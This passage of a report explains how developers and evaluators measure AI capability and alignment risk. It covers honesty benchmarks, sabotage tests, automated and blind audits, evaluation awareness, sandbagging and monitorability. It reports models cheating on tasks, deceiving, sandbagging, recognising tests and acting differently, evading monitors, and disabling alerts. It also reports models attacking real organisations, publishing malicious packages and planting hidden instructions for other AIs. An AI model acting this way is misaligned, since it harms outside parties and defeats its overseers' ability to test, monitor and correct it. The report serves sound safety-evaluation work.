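A failure rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 failures in a million uses. A developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that there will be at most 100, and about three million to show that there will be at most one. For a widely used model, finding no problems in 300 tests is therefore very weak reassurance unless each failure does little harm.

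The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials are ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the assistant either always or never fails at a given task, the clinic has in effect run ten trials. The highest failure rate compatible with the results is then 26 per cent. The rule is no help against attackers, because they search for inputs that make the assistant fail.

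When an organisation can't run enough trials to show that a system meets its risk tolerance, it can make each failure less harmful, add a safeguard or release the system to fewer people.

### Scores as a lower bound

A test score shows what a model did with the help it had. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the model's full capability, such as by writing better instructions, supplying tools, and allowing more time or attempts. Without it, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. According to Smith, NIST's draft notes that even doing more reasoning before answering can raise a model's score.

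Extra attempts matter in a hacking task, as they do in getting past a filter. A criminal who can see whether an attack worked will try again if it failed, so the relevant figure is the chance of succeeding at least once. For the bank's customer, who reads one answer and acts on it, the success rate per attempt is more useful.

A low score, like a failed search for jailbreaks, is good evidence only if the testers tried hard. The developer should also report whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. If the last doubling of the number of attempts raised the score from 30 to 40 per cent, the testers stopped too early.

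A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the score isn't inflated. Contamination, lenient tests and cheating can all give a model credit for things it can't do. A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### When the test is too easy

A test can rule out a capability only as long as models fail a good part of it. Once a model breaks into every practice network in a test, for example, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a model that could attack a real water company from one that could not.

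Models can quickly reach the top of a test's scale. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Anthropic had the same problem with its quick biology tests, which could no longer distinguish low risk from high. A developer then needs a harder test or another kind of evidence. Both take time to prepare, so the developer should start before models reach the top of the scale.

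METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. This measure has no built-in maximum, but estimating it requires tasks long enough that the best models fail. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. For a person working 40 hours a week, those estimates range from about a day and a half to more than six and a half weeks.

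Counting a cheated run as a success raises the estimate, and counting it as a failure lowers it. Neither choice is clearly right, because a shortcut to a good score doesn't show whether the model can do the work. METR did not consider these estimates robust. Two of them are also well above 16 hours, beyond which METR regards results from its current tasks as unreliable.

If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it under one way of counting cheating and above it under the other two. The developer would have to decide before the test how to count cheating, or treat the whole range as the result. It should also report how often the model cheats, because that is evidence about the model's propensity, which a single capability score doesn't show. For some decisions, this may be the most important result.

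### Comparing people with and without AI

Benchmarks measure what a model does, but misuse risk depends on what a person can do with it. An uplift study measures this directly by having one group do a task with AI and another do the same task without it. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Such a study can provide one of the hardest figures to estimate in a risk model, the change in an attacker's chance of success.

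*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public laboratory study of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

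Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The group with AI did, however, have the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85 per cent. They devised this analysis after the low completion rates became apparent, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main result.

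The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time. A developer that read "no significant difference" as "no uplift" would be seriously mistaken.

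Elicitation was also limited. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Those who used AI more did no better at the one task where the researchers could test this. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This use of AI is realistic for the novices in the trial, but the results are weak evidence of how people more skilled at using AI would perform. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, so the success rates can't simply be applied to criminals.

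The trial's relevance to later models is even more doubtful. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. It focused on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 of 60 participants in the AI group with choosing suitable materials, but many of them had requested a mixture of right and wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 participants made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked.

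Twelve participants completed the task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29. The practical work may therefore have been a smaller obstacle than it seemed, and bad advice from the models a larger one. It is impossible to know whether the others would have succeeded with a better plan, and people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. The reanalysis is still a good example of a construct validity problem in a careful trial, because requesting the right materials was a poor measure of knowing which ones to use.

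Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions much better. They conclude that future studies could find more uplift. This is plausible, but novices may not be able to follow a model's advice even when it is correct, and only another trial could measure how well they do. Until then, the upper limit of 2.62 should not be treated as a ceiling for current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

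Uplift studies are also slow. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out six months later.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced an initial public draft of guidance for these studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. The biology trial suggests two problems that such guidance must address. Researchers need a good estimate of how many people succeed without AI before they choose the study's size, and decision-makers need a way to judge whether an old result still applies to a new model.

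### Too little treatment or too much

Whether a scoring error leads to too little or too much treatment depends on whether a high score indicates more risk or less. A high score on a test of hacking ability is a reason to strengthen safeguards, while a high score on a test of the bank's assistant is a reason to relax them. A marking scheme so strict that it fails correct work therefore makes a dangerous model look safer than it is and a reliable assistant look less reliable.

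| Error | Effect when testing a dangerous capability | Effect when testing reliability or a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work counts as a failure | Too little treatment | Too much |
| Incomplete work counts as a success | Too much | Too little |
| The model saw the answers in training | Too much | Too little |
| Testers make too little effort | Too little | Too little, if they attack a safeguard half-heartedly |
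| Testers read a small number of clean trials as a rate of zero | Too little | Too little |
| The test is saturated | Too much, if the developer assumes the worst; too little, if it takes the levelling-off as the model's limit | Too little, if near-perfect scores hide important differences |
| People apply an old uplift study to a newer model | Usually too little | Not applicable |

Weak testing and small samples are particularly worrying because they lead to too little risk treatment in both columns. They are also the cheapest mistakes, since a developer who tests less saves money and gets a more reassuring result. This can happen without bad faith, because a team with a launch date will naturally look harder for faults in a test result that would block the launch than in one that would allow it.

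Test errors that exaggerate a danger are easier to discover than errors that understate it, because an unnecessary safeguard annoys customers and costs money, which gives the developer a reason to check the test. An overlooked danger may produce no sign until someone is harmed. When the possible harm is severe, a developer should therefore require stronger evidence to accept a reassuring result than an alarming one, and spend its limited testing budget on checking results that would let it reduce its safeguards.

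## How do organisations try to measure alignment?

To find out how a model behaves when nobody has asked for something dangerous, developers measure alignment-relevant properties, which are traits that bear on whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. Hacking benchmarks and uplift studies reveal little about these propensities because they show only what happens after a dangerous request.

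The clinic's email assistant could fail on any of the properties that developers now report on:

| Property | A failure at the clinic | What testers count |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The assistant confirms an appointment that it had failed to book | Statements that contradict the model's other answers |
| Avoiding deception | It deletes the record of an email it sent to the wrong patient | Attempts to mislead people or hide actions from them |
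| Not exploiting flaws in a task's scoring | Told to reduce the number of open queries, it closes them unanswered | Passes that the model got through a shortcut |
| Not sabotaging | It weakens the filter that checks its emails | Harmful actions hidden inside ordinary work |
| Staying within authorised scope | It logs in with a receptionist's password | Use of access nobody gave it |
| Accepting correction | It keeps sending emails after a member of staff tells it to stop | Runs in which it resists or works round an instruction |

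These properties overlap. An assistant that uses the password and then erases the login has exceeded its scope and deceived the clinic, so adding up the rates would count one incident twice. Developers may also use a word more narrowly than their readers do. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses "sabotage risk" only for a model's autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That definition probably excludes the weakened filter, even though it is sabotage in the everyday sense.

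### From a vague word to a number

Anthropic tests honesty partly with MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025. MASK defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, so a false statement that the model believes doesn't count as a lie.

Nobody can look up a model's beliefs. The testers therefore ask a neutral question several times and treat a consistent answer as the belief. Then they ask about the same fact in a situation that puts pressure on the model to lie. They might tell it to act as the spokesman for a company whose product failed a safety test, and have a journalist ask about the test. Another model compares the two answers and classifies the spokesman's reply as consistent, contradictory or evasive. The score is:

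honesty = 1 − (contradictory answers / all questions)

Suppose a model gives 600 consistent answers, 150 contradictory ones and 250 evasive ones. It scores 85 per cent because only contradictory answers count against it, although it lied in 20 per cent of its straight answers. A model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Evasion may be acceptable in a spokesman, but not in an assistant that a patient asks about her test results.

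Because MASK ignores sincere mistakes, Anthropic measures those separately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up factual claims slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. A model that says "I don't know" less often can give both more correct answers and more made-up ones, which a single figure for honesty would hide.

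To test whether the clinic's assistant stays within its scope, a tester first has to define that scope. Suppose the assistant may use only the accounts the clinic gave it. The tester then sets up a task that the assistant could complete by breaking this rule. A patient wants to move an appointment, and the assistant has no access to the calendar, but an old email contains a receptionist's password. A run counts as a breach if the assistant uses that password to get into the calendar. In this invented test, it does so in 12 of 200 runs, or 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 to 10 per cent.

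In another eight runs, the assistant tries the password on the wrong account and fails. If the tester counts attempts, the rate is 10 per cent. Counting successes gives a closer measure of the harm, but counting attempts is better for judging the assistant's propensity, because the eight failures were due to a lack of skill rather than restraint.

The temptation is present in all 200 runs but rare in practice. If one email in 1,000 creates such a situation, the clinic's 50,000 emails a year will produce 50 of them, and about three breaches. The clinic has to get that rate from its own emails, because the test doesn't measure it.

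### Staged situations

Scripted scenarios like this one let testers put many models in the same situation and compare their actions. Testers then infer from these actions what each model would do in similar situations.

Some scripts are easy to score. If a programming task is impossible to solve honestly, any pass must come from a shortcut, so testers don't have to debate what the model was doing. Other scripts measure how well a model could misbehave if it tried. In SHADE-Arena, testers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while another model watches for suspicious behaviour. The score is the share of runs in which the model completes both tasks unnoticed. It measures a capability, because the testers told the model to do the harmful task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports near-zero success rates at this kind of stealth, which limits the harm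 the model could do in secret even if its propensities were bad.

Writing scripts by hand is slow, and nobody can write one for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't thought of. Automated auditing partly solves these problems by having one model probe another. Anthropic published Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing, in October 2025, and later added more scenarios and a check on how realistic they are. A person writes a short brief, such as "see whether the model hides a mistake in the accounts". An auditor model then invents a company, plays its employees and fabricates the results when the tested model looks something up. If one approach leads nowhere, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on a list of behaviours.

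Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5.5 covered roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Few teams could run and score that many by hand. But the scores are an automated judge's interpretation of the transcripts, so somebody has to check a sample of them against human judgement.

The average mark can also hide rare but severe results. Suppose the judge marks deception from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme). If a model gets a 1 in 1,980 scenarios and a 10 in 20, its average is 1.09. A model that gets a 1 in 1,820 scenarios and a 2 in 180 has the same average, although it is never more than slightly deceptive. Developers should therefore report the worst results as well as the average. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a chart that does this.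 The runs of Mythos Preview cluster at 1 to 2 for both deception and reckless use of tools, while some runs of Opus 4.6 reach 8 or 9.

### Reasoning and internal activity

Testers often can't tell from an action alone why a model took it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of intent. If the clinic's assistant opens the wrong record, its reasoning may show that it confused two patients with the same surname, or that it noticed the difference and opened the record anyway. The clinic would treat the first problem with better labels and the second with tighter access. But testers see only the text, and they infer that it reflects how the model reached its decision.

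Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model while it works, looking for patterns that accompany a concept such as lying or being tested. These patterns may not cause the model's behaviour, so researchers sometimes suppress a pattern and see what changes.

Anthropic suppressed the internal activity it had linked to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the result Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly going along with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had little effect on other tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it still depends on having found the right pattern of activity and not having disturbed anything else.

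### Testing the auditors

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed a flaw. A blind audit measures how well auditors find flaws. One team trains a model with a deliberate flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in 2025 in which four teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model. The flaw was a tendency to exploit known errors in the system that scored the model's answers during training. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This suggests that access matters a lot for finding hidden flaws, and outside evaluators often have no more access than the fourth team had.

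Of these methods, only a blind audit gives a detection rate, and the others badly need one. But three of four teams succeeding is a small sample, and all the teams examined the same model. A flaw that researchers plant may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

### Reviewing real use

Developers also look for misbehaviour in genuine work. Anthropic monitors how its staff use new models and reports incidents as a share of completions (single responses by the model). *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent, or two in a million. Staged tests measure what a model does after testers have written a bad start to its response. In these tests, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to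 48 per cent for Opus 4.6.

The low percentages can mislead readers who want to know how many jobs are affected, because an agent may need 200 completions to finish one programming job. If each incident happens in a different job, a rate of 0.01 per cent of completions means that about 2 per cent of jobs have an incident. The rate also includes only the incidents that monitoring catches. If monitoring catches half of them, the true rate is twice as high.

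According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI tested the model before release on traffic resembling real use, checking whether it invented results from software tools or presented partial answers as complete.

Old records can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

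### Claude Opus 5.5: better scores, worse verdict

These incidents affected the verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic had released Opus 5 on 24 July, six days before it disclosed the incidents.

For Opus 5, Anthropic used nearly all the methods above. It collected informal reports from early users, monitored internal use, reviewed training data, ran the automated audit, tested honesty, examined internal activity and measured the model's ability to evade safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran its own tests. Opus 5 got the best audit results of any Claude model up to then. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, it tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. Anthropic judged that these attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's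 own.

Anthropic concluded that the alignment risk from Opus 5 was "very low", mainly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5. It had already judged Fable 5's risk to be very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. This reasoning is sound as long as the earlier judgement was right. The scale is also coarse, since in June Anthropic had rated Claude Sonnet 5's risk "very low" too, while acknowledging that it posed more risk than earlier Sonnet models.

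In its August Risk Report, Anthropic changed its label for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, accordingly assessed this risk as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 scored better on the audit than any model before it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still rated the overall risk "low", a worse verdict than Opus 5 received, even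 though Opus 5.5 had better scores.

This is consistent because the incidents were evidence about Anthropic's measurements as well as its models. If models that looked good in the audit could break into real companies, a good audit result deserves less trust, including one for the next model. A more capable model can also be riskier even if it misbehaves less often. *Section 4a*, another part of the unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

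In tests as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Mowshowitz notes in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that it tended to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, and to drop its own doubts and plans. He sees these tendencies as part of a strong deference to people, which also made it more likely to ask before a destructive action. Such a model will do well on tests of accepting correction but badly on tests of resisting impostors, and an overall alignment score could hide this trade-off.

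### How the evidence becomes "low"

Anthropic bases the verdict on an argument in its August Risk Report. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The test results support only some of these claims.

Their role is clearest in the claim that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence for it:

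- experience with earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely"
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, which makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the training of the models in question, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the alignment assessment, which makes it "unlikely"

Together these kinds of evidence are supposed to justify "very unlikely". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a severe hidden flaw before the assessment, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. When the assessment finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2 per cent with a detection rate of 80 per cent, but only to about 7 per cent with a detection rate of 30 per cent. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, and blind audits have so far given only a rough idea of it. The kinds of evidence may also share a weakness. If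 earlier models had a flaw that the same audit missed, experience with those models adds little.

Anthropic acknowledges some of this. It says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, that their propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find. It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe caused by undetected flaws that affect all of a model's behaviour. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that there are no such flaws.

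Outsiders have checked little of the alignment assessment of Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the model before release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and stated that it did not assess the model's alignment.

The verdict was still "low" in November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complains that such assessments are "a function of vibes". This is too harsh, because the argument lists its claims and limitations. But it is hard to say which audit score would have moved the verdict to "moderate", and a verdict is a weak basis for deciding on safeguards if no stated result could change it.

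Anthropic does adapt its tests in response to events, which is valuable, though these tests come after the failure. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

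### The UK government's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are a useful comparison because an outside body measured the rate of one specific behaviour, supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra had, without being asked, completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

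OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within scope ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent results, although the system card described tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks and created fake identities.

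Both sets of results can be correct. The tests presented different situations, and a model can leave a clearly marked target alone while attacking something that its instructions don't mention. AISI's rate also depends on skill, because it counts completed attacks. If both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but Astra nearly always succeeded and Sol succeeded one time in five, the results would look much like AISI's even though the models were equally likely to attempt an attack. The rate of completed attacks measures danger better, but only the rate of attempts could show whether Astra was worse aligned.

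The number of runs also affects how precise the rates are. If AISI had run each model 48 times, for example, the rates would correspond to 14 and three attacks, with 95 per cent intervals of about 18 to 43 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent respectively. The difference would probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

AISI tested Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The public version has those filters, so the rate doesn't describe what customers should expect. It is more relevant to trusted testers with fewer restrictions, OpenAI's own staff and anyone who steals the weights. Real software maintainers might also have noticed an attack that worked in the simulation, and Astra might have recognised the simulation and behaved differently than it would in a real setting.

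AISI has also run tests outside simulations. In an earlier cyber evaluation, it deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations, but knew of no resulting harm. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under those conditions. Most of the incidents involved Mythos 5. In one, an agent submitted a change to somebody's software that contained hidden instructions for other AI systems, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

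Willison is right that these conditions made the attacks easier, but they don't explain why the agents attacked anyone outside their task, which is the propensity in question. The realistic test gives better evidence that a model would act this way in the world, while the simulation allows many more runs without endangering anyone. The Astra result is strong enough to justify isolating such agents and monitoring them closely during offensive security work, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often Astra misbehaves when it drafts emails.

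### What the frameworks offer

General AI risk management frameworks give organisations places to record alignment measurements but little help in making them. NIST's Measure function has no subcategory for whether a system is honest or stays within its instructions, though an organisation could cover both under safety. A company could follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 without having considered whether its system stays within its instructions.

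The Berkeley profile for general-purpose models is more helpful because it draws developers' attention to risks such as models that deceive people or escape human control. But it leaves developers to score the tests for these risks themselves.

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. It defines loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories must assess, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also lists propensities that can contribute to systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent, resistance to having goals changed and collusion with other AI systems.

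But propensities matter less in the Code's acceptance criteria, because developers may define their risk tiers by capabilities alone, even for loss of control. Two models with equal hacking skills would then fall into the same tier, even if one attacked outsiders in 6 per cent of test runs and the other in 29 per cent.

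## Why can a good alignment result mislead?

Even a developer that included propensities in its risk tiers could put a dangerous model in a low tier, because a good result on an alignment test has several possible explanations. When the startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploit flaws in a task's scoring, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The model may rarely cheat, but it may also have recognised the tests, have cheated in ways the graders missed, or be inclined to cheat only in situations unlike the 25 scenarios Gray Swan used.

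### The model may recognise the test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that this threatens the evaluations behind the three leading developers' thresholds.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in 2025, using a version of the model o3 that had not yet had safety training. OpenAI gave more detail in March 2026 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. During training meant to improve its abilities, the model went from writing that it was in an alignment test in 2 per cent of such tests to doing so in 20.6 per cent, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests at that stage. The rate on capability tests stayed at zero, so the model had not started mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

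Newer models also show a lot of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures of 36, 35 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the one for o3, because Anthropic examined internal activity while OpenAI counted written remarks. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

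A decision-maker also needs to know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this, as cheema complains. Two other studies estimate it, with opposite results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 per cent of runs on one task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered just this task, and the post calls it very tentative.

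OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. All six did so less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

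A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of runs where they guessed the purpose correctly. The figure was only 22.8 per cent where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

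The best reply to worries about evaluation awareness is that its effect may be small or may even make models look worse. When Anthropic suppressed the awareness of Opus 4.6, some misbehaviour increased, but only modestly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, adds that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for comparing models. But a developer that wants to compare a model with a risk tolerance needs the rate itself, and awareness can distort it:

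measured rate = share of runs with awareness × rate with awareness + share without × rate without

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it recognises a test and in 5 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 3.4 per cent. In real use, where it suspects a test only 10 per cent of the time, the rate is 4.6 per cent, so the error is fairly small. If its successor recognises 95 per cent of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.2 per cent while the real rate stays at 4.6 per cent. The developer would see a large improvement that had not happened. The developer would also have very few test runs in which the model didn't recognise the test, and those are the runs that could reveal the mistake.

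### The model may hold back

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly threatens capability tests. A model that hides its hacking skills could lead a developer to choose weaker safeguards than the model needs.

OpenAI describes a test in which the model learns that a high score will have an undesirable consequence, such as OpenAI not deploying it. The finished version of o3 deliberately underperformed in about one run in ten, more often than before its later training, so alignment training had not removed the behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can also underperform without the company's monitors detecting it.

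OpenAI replies that Astra did this mostly when testers told it to evade the monitors, and that in other tests it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Being able to hide is different from tending to hide, but OpenAI is using propensity tests to make up for a weakness in capability tests, and the model may recognise the propensity tests too.

Test scores alone rarely show whether a model held back. GPT-6.2 scored slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might be the reason. Chance or a change in training could also explain a small drop. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway, so hidden skill at that level would not have changed its safeguards, but hidden Critical capabilities would matter a great deal.

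### Written reasoning may leave out what matters

Developers rely on models' written reasoning to catch both problems, but that reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and the system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra, according to Forkast.

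The same overview calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. However, a model that is harder to monitor may receive fewer flags for that reason alone. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks and been caught in 80 per cent of them, or misbehaved in 100 and been caught in 40 per cent. The monitors see actions as well as reasoning, so their detection rate probably didn't fall that far, but the flag counts alone can't show how much of the difference is due to better behaviour.

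Written reasoning is probably still useful, because a model that plans something complicated may need to work it out in writing, where a monitor can read it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary text, and thinks the model's ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

That limit could disappear if models do more of their reasoning internally. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so a model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability. The trend extends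 beyond OpenAI. In June, Anthropic described the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

### Failures may be rare or need a long task

A model could reason openly and never recognise a test, yet still fail in situations the tests don't cover. A few hundred clean runs are little evidence against a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

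Short tests can also miss failures that become more likely over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something harmful in each hour of work, a one-hour test will almost always find nothing, but the chance of harm over 72 hours of work is about 7 per cent. Longer tasks may give an agent more reason to cheat. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a METR report from May 2026 found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

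Some failures do harm only when a model has real access. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts. In a test without a monitoring system, the same misunderstanding would have had no effect. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses another case, where OpenAI took a highly autonomous internal model offline because of how it behaved in use.

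Developers can search for such failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

The auditors keep changing the situation until something goes wrong. This is a good way to discover possible failures, but the situations are chosen to produce them, so the results don't show how often they will happen. To estimate a rate, a developer needs records of ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take a long time to appear in such records and that its monitors may miss some of them.

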